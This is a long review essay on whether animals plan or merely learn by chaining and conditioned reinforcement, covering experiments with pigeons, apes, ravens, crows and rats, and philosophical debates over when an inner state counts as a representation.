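Good performance is weak evidence for any one mechanism, since there is usually one best way to behave and several mechanisms may find it. Errors are more informative. In an experiment P. B. Cronin published in 1980, pigeons chose between a red and a green light, and only pecks at red earned food, after a delay of 60 seconds. For one group, a white light filled the delay whichever colour the bird had pecked. These birds never learned the difference. For a second group, pecking red led to a yellow light and pecking green to a blue one, and the birds came to choose red about 95 per cent of the time.

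A third group saw both colours during the delay, in an order that depended on the choice. Red led to yellow, then blue, then food. Green led to blue, then yellow, then nothing. These pigeons chose green, the wrong light, about 90 per cent of the time. Chaining explains this because blue comes just before food and so gains conditioned value, and pecking green is the quickest way to see blue. Enquist and colleagues got the same result in simulation by assuming that a pigeon cannot tell whether a blue light is the first or second light of the delay.

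Much of the explanation depends on that assumption. A pigeon with a simple world model, a list of which light follows which choice and which light comes before food, would also choose green if it confused the two blue lights in the same way. It would predict blue after pecking green, and food after blue. Cronin's result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that pigeons remember the whole order of events, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they predict one step at a time.

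In another well-known failure, the professional animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland taught a raccoon to put a token in a box for food. It learned quickly, but over time it began to hold on to the token instead. Enquist and colleagues reproduce this by giving the action "keep the token" a β of 3 and every other action a β of 1. The higher β represents an inherited tendency to hold on to food. It has no effect until the token has gained value, so the bad habit appears late.

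### Apes and ravens that seem to plan

Conditioned reinforcement can lead an animal to do something that is rewarded only later, so it is relevant to experiments that seem to show animals planning. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published the first of these in 2006. They taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects, and sent it to a waiting room. An hour later, or 14 hours later in one version, the ape could come back and use whatever it had taken. The apes took the right tool more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

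*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reported a similar result with five hand-raised ravens. Four learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and four learned to exchange a token for food with a person. The birds then chose from a tray holding the right object and three distractors, and had to wait 15 minutes before they could use it. In the token version, they picked the token in 143 of 144 choices. With a 17-hour wait, they chose and used the tool in 89 per cent of trials and the token in 96 per cent. A third experiment added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens passed it up for the tool or token about 74 per cent of the time, although they always took it when neither was on offer. When the apparatus or the bartering partner was available straight away, they passed it up every time.

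Kabadayi and Osvath argued that a habit formed during the test could not explain the ravens' choices, because all eight first choices (one per bird for each kind of object) were correct. They also argued that if the ravens chose the object simply because they had come to like it, the delay should have made no difference. The delay did make a difference, so the researchers concluded that the birds were taking account of how far off the future event was.

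Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, ran both studies through the chaining model. He used the same settings throughout: every behaviour started with a value of 1, the good reward had a value of 6 and the small one 2, the learning rate was 0.2 and β was 1. He then gave 500 simulated subjects roughly the same training and test trials as the real animals. The ravens had 35 rewarded trials with the token before the first test, and had also had a chance to learn that the distractors were useless. The token had therefore gained a high conditioned value by then, so the model predicts correct first choices.

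Learning from reward could also explain why the ravens chose the tool less often in the delayed tests. In those tests the raven picked up the tool once without result and again, after the wait, with a reward, so only every second choice of it was rewarded. By rough arithmetic, if every choice of the tool is rewarded, its value approaches 6, and against a small reward worth 2 and three distractors worth nothing, the choice rule picks the tool about 97 per cent of the time. If half the choices are rewarded, its value is nearer 3, and the rule picks it about two-thirds of the time. The ravens chose it 100 per cent of the time without a delay and 74 per cent with one.

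The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, including the ravens' better performance, which Lind attributes to their longer training and their experience with the distractors. However, the simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the tool, and the real birds' performance with the token dropped more than the simulated birds' when the small reward appeared. When Lind removed conditioned values from the model, the simulated animals never learned to prefer the tool and took the small reward more and more often. So learning from reward can explain these experiments, but only when the model includes conditioned values.

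Mulcahy and Call's last experiment was a control in which two new apes got a reward if they brought the tool back, without having to use it. They brought it back only twice in 16 trials, so Mulcahy and Call concluded that reward for carrying the tool could not explain the earlier success. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in that experiment, and so harder to learn. That is plausible, but his simulation fits the results of this experiment worst.

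Lind concludes only that learning from reward cannot be ruled out for these studies. Stockholm University's press notice, *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, goes further, saying the study rejects human-like planning in these animals. A simulation that reproduces a result cannot rule out planning, since an animal that plans might have produced the same result. Lind also notes that learning from reward has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, but those programs also searched ahead using the rules of the game.

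*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to earlier critics, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures that one cannot currently perceive, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind accepts the definition and points out that his simulated animals satisfy it, although they cannot imagine outcomes or compare them. If so, the two sides agree about the behaviour but use "planning" for different things, and they still disagree about the mechanism.

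A better test would make an object's past value useless as a guide. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind. Researchers from both camps worked on the study and agreed on the design beforehand. They taught crows to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. A crow then saw one apparatus with food in it, chose a tool from a tray in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The right tool changed from one trial to the next, and the tool that had earned the most food in training was never right. Of the four crows tested, three chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 trials out of 10 and the fourth in 3, where chance would give 2.

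A fixed value for each tool cannot produce choices that depend on which apparatus the crow saw earlier. A value that depends on both the tool and the remembered apparatus could, because the crows had already learned which tool went with which apparatus. Boeckle and colleagues concede that they cannot completely exclude some kind of associative learning. But even if the crows chose by association, they had to remember for five minutes which apparatus they had seen and use that memory to choose. In a related test, described in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), crows succeeded in using one tool to get another while each stage of the problem was out of sight of the others.

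Lind leaves food-hoarding birds out of his model because hoarding probably rests on specialised inherited abilities. Western scrub-jays store food where they have learned to expect no breakfast, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that Canada jays did not do this.

### How well animals remember order

To plan by replaying past events, an animal would have to remember their order. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, argue that animals are bad at this and that chaining doesn't require it. A chaining animal responds to its current state, so it can carry out a long sequence of actions without remembering a sequence of stimuli.

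On one account, animals keep a separate fading trace of each recent stimulus. A bird that sees green and then red would have a weak trace of green and a strong trace of red, but no record of the order as such. In one experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to sound patterns such as ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. If they had learned the rule "starts and ends with the same sound", they should have responded to ABBA. They mostly did not, but they did respond to ABAB. That makes sense if the latest sounds dominate, because ABBA ends in BBA, which they had learned to ignore, while ABAB ends in BAB, which had earned them food.

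*Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (Watanabe and Tsuji, 2026) cites an analysis of 108 experiments on 14 species that found systematic errors of the kind fading memory traces would produce, though the analysis did not compare the trace model with rival explanations. It also reports that bonobos failed to learn to tell blue-then-yellow from other pairs of colours after an average of 2,370 trials. Budgerigars are the main exception, because in an earlier study five out of six transferred a pattern of sounds to new sounds. Lind and Jon-And object that the birds were still being rewarded during that test and might have learned the answers then. Watanabe and Tsuji reply that the birds did better than chance from the first presentation. But when Watanabe and Tsuji tried the same patterns with pictures, two of their four budgerigars were still failing after more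 than 10,000 trials, and the only one to finish the training did not transfer the pattern to new pictures. Eight out of ten students learned it in under 30 trials on average and transferred it perfectly.

The artificial tasks may put animals at a disadvantage. In Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, an experimenter put a paper towel and some food into an upright tube in either order. If the towel went in first, it stopped the food from falling through, so the order mattered for an obvious physical reason. No chimpanzee learned to tell the orders apart within the planned 300 trials, though one did after 324. The monkeys did not reach the test. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, read this as one more failure, which is the more natural reading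 of the animal results. They do not discuss the human children, who found the version without the physical connection difficult until the age of 10 or 11. The children's difficulty suggests that people's skill with arbitrary sequences depends a good deal on schooling and practice.

Poor memory for order limits the kind of planning animals could do, but it does not show that they have no world model. An animal could store separate facts for years, such as that the chain turns on the light and that the lever gives food once the light is on, and combine them when needed, without ever having remembered a sequence. Lind and Jon-And emphasise that memories of what actions lead to are long-lasting, unlike memories of arbitrary stimuli, but their model stores only how good the result was.

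### Is the account simpler, and is it free of representations?

Many researchers would prefer chaining to planning even if both fitted the data equally well, because chaining is simpler. They usually cite the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Enquist and colleagues similarly defend their model on the grounds that it has only three equations, uses only information the animal has at the time, and could have evolved from simpler learning by the addition of conditioned reinforcement.

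The model has only three equations but many parameters. Enquist and colleagues let the learning rates, β and primary values vary with the stimulus and the animal's internal state, and β and the learning rate for actions can also vary with the behaviour. Modelling the raccoon required a separate setting for one action in one situation. Some settings have independent support, since hamsters readily learn to dig for food but not to groom for it, and rats connect illness with flavours much more easily than with sounds. But if a theorist can choose the settings after seeing the behaviour, the model can fit almost anything. The basic model also assumes that the animal knows which state it is in, and recognising that a half-open pine cone is the same sort of thing as yesterday's may be a large part of the problem.

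Morgan's canon is about which faculties are lower, and a lower faculty may need more assumptions to explain the same behaviour. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude higher processes where there is independent evidence that the animal has them. The canon is a reasonable rule about who has to produce the evidence, but a weak guide to what is probably going on in a raven. A prediction that an animal will make a strange mistake, like the one Cronin's pigeons made, is a much better guide.

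The other difficulty is that chaining may involve representations after all. Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, describe the stored value of a stimulus as "the animal's estimate" of how much reward it can expect afterwards. An estimate is about something and can be wrong. The blue light's high value seems to indicate that food is coming, and it leads the pigeon to peck green, though no food follows. The stored value is therefore a candidate for a representation.

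A sceptic can answer that the equations would be the same if we called *w* the strength of a connection rather than an estimate, and that the history of reward explains that strength. Skinner would have said that the word "estimate" adds nothing. It adds something if saying what the state is supposed to track explains the pigeon's error better than listing the events that produced it, but people disagree about whether it does.

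Even if the stored values are representations, they contain little information. A value of 0.94 for pressing the lever does not specify whether the reward is a food pellet, water or a drop of sugar solution. It also leaves out what the lever does and what happens next, so the learner has no model of the world that it could use for planning. The value changes only when the rat goes through the experience again, so in the test with worthless pellets, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, a chaining rat should keep pressing at first.

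## When an inner state counts as a representation

The stored value that led Cronin's pigeons to peck the wrong light could be an estimate of coming food or merely the strength of a connection. Choosing between these descriptions requires a test for representation. On the simplest test, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Stored values correlate with food, so they would count as representations, but so would far too many other states.

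### Why correlation is not enough

An inner state that represents something can usually misrepresent it, and correlation alone can't account for such errors. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and mistakes it for a cat. If her inner state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "cat or small fox", and she would have made no mistake.

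Requiring a stricter correlation does not help. The American philosopher Fred Dretske, who did most to develop the idea, said that a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background circumstances, the state never occurs without that condition. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate visitors. It would not indicate them falsely, because a state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold.

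Reliable correlations are also common. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, mentions the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections although nobody would say its role is to represent them.

William Ramsey turned this complaint into a general demand. As a graduate student in the 1980s, he kept asking researchers who built neural networks how the units in their models served as representations. They often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, calls his demand the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a state is a representation must say what it stands for and explain how that content matters to the way the system uses the state, beyond the state's role as a mere cause.

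Ramsey thinks that many states called representations are not representations. He considers a state that responds reliably to one kind of stimulus and passes the effect on to be a relay. If relays counted, the claim that minds use representations would mean only that some of their states have specific triggers. He concludes that much neuroscience and neural-network modelling has given up representations while keeping the word, and is closer to behaviourism than its practitioners suppose.

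Some philosophers think Ramsey dismissed such detectors too quickly. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, counts them as representations, but only in systems that scientists regard as organisms. That may well be how scientists use the word, but it does not answer Ramsey's question about what the state contributes, because a state that only relays a signal does no more than that when it is inside an organism.

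### A toad and a strip of card

The standard test case is a toad hunting worms. A toad will turn towards a dark strip that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and snap at it. Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, summarises what is known of the mechanism from a book by the philosopher Karen Neander. Three kinds of cell carry signals from the toad's retina to its midbrain, but their responses do not match the toad's behaviour. The responses of T5-2 cells, further along the pathway in the optic tectum, do match it. The optic tectum contains several maps of the visual field. Each T5-2 cell fires when something worm-like moves through its patch of the field, and the firing makes the toad turn towards that patch without further processing.

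If the toad has a representation of its prey, T5-2 firing almost certainly carries it. But the description so far also fits a relay that takes a moving strip as input and produces a turn as output.

A family of theories known as teleosemantics also takes history into account. On these theories, a state's content depends on its function or the functions of the systems that make and use it. A thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why things of its kind spread or persisted. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping helped their owners survive, so only pumping is their function. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, these theories can allow for states that misrepresent. A frog with a damaged thalamus, another part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Its prey-detecting state still correlates with something but no longer performs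 its function.

In the best-known version, by Ruth Millikan, a representation passes between a producer and a consumer that have evolved or learned to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beavers nearby dive. Diving has benefited beavers when there was danger at that place and time, so the splash represents danger there and then. In general, a representation's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers exist. In the toad, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the machinery for catching prey.

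### Food, or a small moving thing?

On Millikan's theory, T5-2 firing represents food, because catching prey helped toads only when the prey was edible. Neander argued that the visual system responds to shape and movement, not nourishment, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nourishment. She concluded that the firing represents something worm-shaped moving at a certain place. When a toad snaps at a strip of card, Millikan's theory implies that it has misrepresented the card, while Neander's implies that it has represented the card correctly but gets no food.

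Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for dealt with Fodor's general worry about frogs, but it does not settle whether the toad's inner state represents the shape or the food. Toads got the food by detecting the shape, so detecting the shape and getting the food both helped cause the mechanism to spread.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two reasons why it is unclear what a toad's visual state represents. First, the state could represent different links in the causal chain, such as the worm itself or the pattern of light it casts on the retina. Millikan can answer this, because the worm is what feeds the toad. Second, the state could represent different properties of the worm. Being nutritious, being small enough to swallow and not being poisonous all help to explain why catching worms benefited toads, and Artiga thinks Millikan's theory leaves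 too many candidates. Critics add that a toad gains nothing from an infected worm, or from a meal taken beside a hungry crow, so perhaps the content is "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that a visual system cannot have the function of signalling such things unless something in its input carries information about them.

Neander's account has the opposite difficulty. Selection favoured the toad's response to worm-like things, but also its response to the light they reflect, since the toad cannot respond to the worm without responding to the light. She therefore adds that the state represents the worm because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way round.

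Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to show how odd Millikan's answers can be. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They like being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, and thereby escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, though a kimu may never have met one and would join a crowd of snorf around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory the state represents red.

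Egan thinks that Neander has won this argument, at least among those who believe in such contents, because her answer fits what the cells pick out. Egan is right if the aim is to explain how toads see, but "food" does better if the aim is to explain why snapping benefits the toad. The toad hunts the same things in the same way whether its cells mean "food" or "moving worm shape", and this is what matters for the dispute over representation.

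The question of what an inner state represents has more substance when an animal can detect the same thing in several ways. Dretske saw this when he considered certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters also leads them down into the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local field. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a creature represents one thing in particular only if it can learn any number of new signs of it. If a toad learned to expect worms from a smell, a sound and the sight of a dish, and the same inner state occurred each time, that state could not stand for any one of those signs. This requirement is too strong as a general rule because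 it would exclude perception that works from birth, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it.

### What else a state might have to do

Biological functions are easy to attribute, and some critics think that teleosemantics makes representations too easy to attribute as well. By its standards, the *E. coli* that turn down their respiration genes when warmed would probably count as representing something like "oxygen is about to run out". The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that attributing representations to bacteria and plants explains nothing that biology has not already explained. Several writers have therefore proposed stricter tests.

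John Haugeland, and Andy Clark with Rick Grush, look for inner states that can be used when the thing they represent is absent. Someone can think about a bagel when there is none around, and so can plan to buy one. A toad's T5-2 cells can fire when there is no worm, as they do for a strip of card, but only while something is moving in front of the toad. The toad therefore can't use them to keep track of a worm that has gone under a leaf. New Caledonian crows did something like planning to buy the bagel when they chose a tool for an apparatus they had last seen five minutes earlier.

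Kim Sterelny's related test is whether a representation is decoupled, meaning that it tracks some feature of the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. A person who believes there is a worm under the leaf might dig it up, leave it for tomorrow or point it out to a friend, whereas T5-2 firing makes a toad turn and hunt.

Ramsey favours structural resemblance as the test. He compares imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. One has rods at its sides, and when a rod is pushed in, the car steers away from that side. Another has a rudder that steers the front wheels as it moves along a groove inside the car. The rods are relays, whereas the groove stands in for the track, as an element in a model stands in for part of what it models. The second car stays on the road because the shape of the groove matches the shape of the track.

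The toad seems to have something similar, since neighbouring cells in its tectum respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. But a resemblance counts as a representation only if the system uses it. The car uses the shape of its groove, and would go off the road if the groove were scrambled. If a surgeon could rearrange the toad's T5-2 cells while leaving every connection as it was, the toad would snap as accurately as before, so it does not use the cells' map-like layout.

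Burge's own test is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same even when its effect on the senses changes. A person sees a friend walking away as constant in size, although the image on the retina shrinks. Burge distinguishes such perception from merely registering sensory information. One could test toads by showing them a short strip nearby and a longer one further away that casts the same image. If T5-2 cells responded identically to both, they would only be registering the image. If their response followed the strip's real length, that would be evidence of perception by Burge's test. He admits that constancy is not an independent criterion, because defining it requires the idea of representation. But it does bear on one of Artiga's two problems, since a state that stays the same while the image changes is unlikely to represent the image.

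Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is easier to satisfy. A system has representations if three conditions normally hold together. It produces some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. And the system produces it using inner parts that correlate with something in the world, or share its structure, in a way the system can exploit. A flower that closes only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, while one that also closes when the light changes barely passes.

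The toad clearly meets Shea's conditions. It catches worms of different lengths in different places, selection explains why it does, and the mechanism works because T5-2 firing correlates with worms. Correlation is therefore part of the account again, but only where a system uses it to achieve something. Shea thinks representation adds to the explanation because correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Michael Rescorla and others think the conditions are too weak, since many plants and bacteria seem to meet them.

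### Dretske's argument from learning

Dretske's argument in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) also bears directly on the selection-and-learning account. He tried to find content inside the kind of explanation that behaviourists already accept. An example is the rat whose presses bring food only while a light is on.

1. Some perceptual state of the rat, call it C, occurs when the light is on and not otherwise. C therefore indicates that the light is on.
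2. Before training, C has no special connection with pressing.
3. Presses that occur during C bring food and other presses bring nothing, so learning connects C to pressing. It connects C, and not some other state of the rat, because C indicates the light.
4. C has now acquired the function of indicating the light, since learning gave it control over pressing for doing so. A state with that function represents the light.
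5. The rat therefore presses partly because of what C represents.

If this account works, "food followed pressing in the light" and "the rat represents that the light is on" are compatible explanations. Any explanation of why reward connected pressing to one inner state rather than another already includes what that state was about.

The obvious objection is that only the vehicle causes behaviour. C makes the rat press because of its electrical and chemical properties, and it would do so whatever it stood for. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske himself worried that a mental state's being a belief might be as irrelevant to what someone does as a brick's having been made in Hoboken is to why it broke the window. The same essay gives the example of a twenty-dollar bill, which shops accept because of how it looks, so a good forgery works just as well.

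In his answer, which he gives again in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor at all. A biological event in the rat triggers the press, and facts about what C indicated explain why that event now leads to pressing. The banknote comparison can also support his answer. A shopkeeper looks only at the note, but people keep accepting notes that look like it because most of them are genuine. Similarly, if C began to occur at random, presses during C would mostly go unrewarded and the connection would weaken.

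A better objection concerns the order of events. When learning connected C to pressing, C merely indicated the light. C acquired the function of indicating the light, and so became a representation, as a result of that learning. Dretske insisted that indicating and representing are different, so he cannot easily use indication to explain the rat's behaviour and then credit representation with explaining it. A past correlation between C and the light explains the connection, and Skinner could have accepted that without changing his views. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to make representation out of correlation and function fails, although the failure points towards a better theory.

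Imaginary duplicates support the same point. Donald Davidson described a Swampman, an exact copy of himself created by a freak collision of particles. A swamp rat that copied the trained rat would press when the light came on, but it would have no history, so on Dretske's theory it would represent nothing. The example shows that present behaviour depends on the past only through the past's physical effects, even if no such rat exists or an accidental copy only seems to have a mind.

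Dretske's argument still shows that learning from reward puts particular inner states in control of behaviour because of how those states relate to the world. It also shows that we cannot explain why the rat's pressing follows the light if we leave those relations out. The argument does not show that C's content does anything once learning is over. It also does not apply to the toad, because the toad's response came largely from selection, and Dretske held that only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains an individual's behaviour.

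### The case against content

Hutto and Myin would object to an earlier step in Dretske's account. They take content to be something that can be true or false, and they argue that no amount of correlation and selection adds up to truth. They call this the hard problem of content. A toad's states may be directed at worms, in the sense that evolution has shaped them to deal with worms, without having any content about worms that could be false. According to Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, they also complain, like Ramsey, that even when naturalistic theories assign contents to states, the states do not contribute as representations.

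Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that the objection conflates the requirement that content be capable of truth or falsity with the requirement that it be fine-grained enough to distinguish two descriptions of the same thing, as a person can think about the morning star without thinking about the evening star. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first requirement and need not meet the second. Their claim about the second is convincing, because a toad could be wrong about whether there is a worm in front of it without having two ways of thinking about worms. Their claim about the first is less secure, because Hutto and Myin can say that a failed snap is only a failure, and that calling it a false representation renames it.

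In *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), Anthony Chemero favours dynamical models, sets of equations that treat an animal and its surroundings as a single system changing over time. He argues that once the equations predict what the animal will do, adding that one of the variables represents something predicts nothing more. Tim van Gelder, who used the governor of a steam engine as the model for this approach, proposed a fair test, which is whether describing a system in terms of representations explains anything we could not explain before. A toad tracking a worm is in constant contact with it, which fits Chemero's view. The crows are harder for his view to accommodate, because any equations that predicted their choices would need a variable that kept track of the hidden apparatus, and one could then ask whether the crow uses that variable as a stand-in for it.

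Egan accepts that inner states matter and that scientists should describe them in detail, but she thinks content adds nothing to the description. Computational theorists explain an ability by identifying a mathematical function that the brain computes. For example, they explain reaching by proposing that the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. The mathematics is the same whatever the positions belong to. It also sets a standard of correctness that does not depend on the system's evolutionary history. A system that adds should go into the state for 100 when given 57 and 43, so it has miscalculated if it goes into the state for 99.

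Applied to the toad, her argument is that scientists have explained how it recognises prey once they have found the cells that matter, then worked out exactly what makes them fire and what their firing does. Saying that T5-2 firing represents a moving worm is "a gloss that adds nothing of theoretical significance", though it is a convenient way of talking.

This may be right about the toad. The argument does not make Egan a behaviourist, because her explanations rely on inner states that Skinner thought irrelevant, and she accepts that those states have mathematical content. She also says that the mathematics alone cannot explain why an ability succeeds without facts about the subject's normal environment, for instance that most moving objects keep their shape. A defender of representation can answer that content belongs here, as the link between the inner process and the things on which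 success depends. The two sides then agree about the cells and the worms but disagree about whether the link belongs in the theory or only in the commentary on it.

### Four questions for judging a case

None of these tests is generally accepted, but they overlap enough to yield four questions that experiments can help answer. None of the questions is about whether a state is conscious.

1. Does the state carry information that goes beyond the present stimulus?
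2. Does the system use the state because it carries that information?
3. Can the state be wrong?
4. Can it serve several goals?

The second question is the hardest to test. Answering it requires evidence that how the state is used depends on the information it carries, for instance that behaviour changes when the state stops being a reliable guide. The answer differs across four cases already described.

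| Inner state | Beyond the stimulus? | Used for that reason? | Can be wrong? | Several goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toad's T5-2 firing | Barely | Yes, through selection | Yes, but content unclear | No |
| Pigeon's stored value for the blue light | Yes, about coming food | Yes, through reward | Yes | Only that of more reward |
| *E. coli*'s response to warming | Yes, about coming loss of oxygen | Yes, through selection | Yes, in the reversed environment | No |
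| Crow's memory of the apparatus | Yes | Probably | Yes, in principle | Not tested |

The bacterium does better on these questions than the toad and nearly as well as the pigeon. Anyone who thinks that bacteria represent nothing must therefore rely mostly on the fourth question, and there are reasons to do so. If a state has only one effect, describing that effect explains almost as much as citing the state's content. If it has many possible uses, the list of effects is long, and what they have in common is the fact that the state represents. The pigeon's stored value falls in between, because it can strengthen any action that turns on the blue light but can contribute only a quantity of reward to a choice.

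For states that direct action, Ward asks a slightly different question, which is whether the state can achieve its outcome through different behaviours. It is a representation only if it can. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger. A state in the premotor cortex, a part of the brain that prepares movements, counts as representing a grasp if it can bring the grasp about with different fingers, from different starting positions and on objects of different shapes.

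To answer the fourth question, an experimenter could train the rat, while it is both hungry and thirsty, to press one lever for pellets and another for water. If the rat learns what each lever gives, and not only how good it is, then the first time it has to choose, it should go to the water lever if it is only thirsty and to the pellet lever if it is only hungry.

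## Actions that follow the present value of their outcome

A rat that has stored only how rewarding each lever has been would fail the test with pellets and water, because the two were equally rewarding while it was both hungry and thirsty. Spoiling a reward also tests whether a rat has stored more than how rewarding each lever has been, as a small calculation shows.

After four rewarded presses, the rat in the chaining example had stored a value of 0.94 for pressing. Suppose an experimenter now feeds it pellets in its home cage and then makes it ill, so that a pellet's value to it falls from 1 to −1. The rat cannot press the lever there, so its stored value for pressing is still 0.94 when it returns to the lever.

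Another rat separately stores the chance that pressing brings a pellet and the value of a pellet. Its estimate of the chance starts at 0 and moves halfway to 1 each time a pellet arrives, so it also reaches 0.94 after four presses. The rat values pressing by multiplying the two numbers.

| | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Value of doing *B* in state *S* | *v*(*S*, *B*), recalled from memory | Sum, over every next state *S*′, of *P*(*S*′ given *S* and *B*) × [*u*(*S*′) + value of the best action in *S*′] |
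| What changes it | Doing *B* in *S*: change in *v*(*S*, *B*) = α × [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*, *B*)] | Any experience that changes *P* or *u* |
| Pressing, after training | 0.94 | 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 |
| Pressing, after the illness | 0.94 | 0.94 × (−1) = −0.94 |

*P* is the animal's estimate of how likely each next state is. The pellet ends the trial, so no later action adds to its value. If β is 5 and the only alternative to pressing is worth 0, both rats press 99 per cent of the time at the end of training. After the illness, the model-free rat still presses 99 per cent of the time, but the model-based rat presses 1 per cent of the time.

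Experimenters test without pellets because a model-free rat would soon learn to stop if its presses brought food that it now disliked. It also learns from unrewarded presses. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value drops to 0.47 after one such press and 0.23 after two. But a model-free rat that still likes pellets would slow down just as fast, so experimenters compare rats with and without the aversion.

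Psychologists call a response a habit if the situation triggers it regardless of what its outcome is now worth. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed only if the animal knows that the action brings the outcome and wants the outcome at the time. Most researchers model habits as model-free choice and goal-directed actions as model-based choice. An animal could have reason to use both, because model-free choice looks up a stored value, which takes almost no effort, while model-based choice compares sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows steeply with each extra step.

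### Learning a maze before there is food in it

The earliest evidence against purely stored values came from adding a reward late. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end from the first day, others only from the third or the seventh. The late groups improved little until they first found food, then made far fewer errors by the next day. Blodgett called this latent learning, which is learning that doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it.

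Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of fourteen T-junctions. As *Tell me why* recounts, one group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found none until the eleventh day. The third group then caught up with the first and even ran faster than it. The rats that never found food improved slightly, perhaps because getting out of the maze was a small reward.

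In the chaining model, value moves back one step per run. The first meal would raise the value of the last junction only. At one run a day, the food would take about two weeks to affect the first junction, whereas the rats needed about a day.

The psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory of learning was the main rival to Tolman's, eventually answered that a better reward makes an animal keener, and that this keenness multiplies the strength of its existing habits. Suppose that being let out of the maze has given a correct turn a value of 0.1 and that a blind alley is worth 0. With β at 5, the rat turns correctly 62 per cent of the time. If food makes the rat ten times as responsive to the difference, raising β to 50, it turns correctly 99 per cent of the time, though it has learned nothing new about the maze.

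Hull's answer may be right about some of the maze results, but it fails for an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe. Some thirsty rats learned to press a lever for water, and others for a sodium solution. The experimenters later deprived them of salt and let them press again with neither liquid available. The rats that had earned sodium pressed more. Both drinks had relieved thirst, so greater keenness should have affected both groups equally. Rats inherit an appetite for salt when they are short of it, but they must have learned, before they needed salt, that this lever supplied it.

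### Spoiling the reward

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, with the lever removed, they let the rats eat one kind of pellet and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. This gave some rats an aversion to the earned pellets and others an aversion to the free ones. When the lever was returned, but no pellets were given, the rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than the others. If the rats had stored only the value of pressing, both groups would have pressed equally often.

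Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the comparison within each animal in 1985. Their rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain, one earning food pellets and the other sugar solution. The experimenters then paired one of the rewards with illness and let the rats choose between lever and chain, again without giving any reward. The rats did less of whichever action had earned the reward paired with illness. General sickness or fear of the chamber would have reduced both actions. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, counts such results as clear evidence that a rat does not press merely because food has strengthened pressing.

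Colwill and Rescorla later used a harder design, summarised in Turner and Balleine's *Stimulus control of habits* (2023). During one signal, each of two actions earned a different reward, and during another signal the experimenters swapped the rewards. After they devalued one reward, the rats used the signal to choose the action that would earn the other. Neither the signal nor the action alone predicted the reward, so the rats must have learned what each action earned during each signal.

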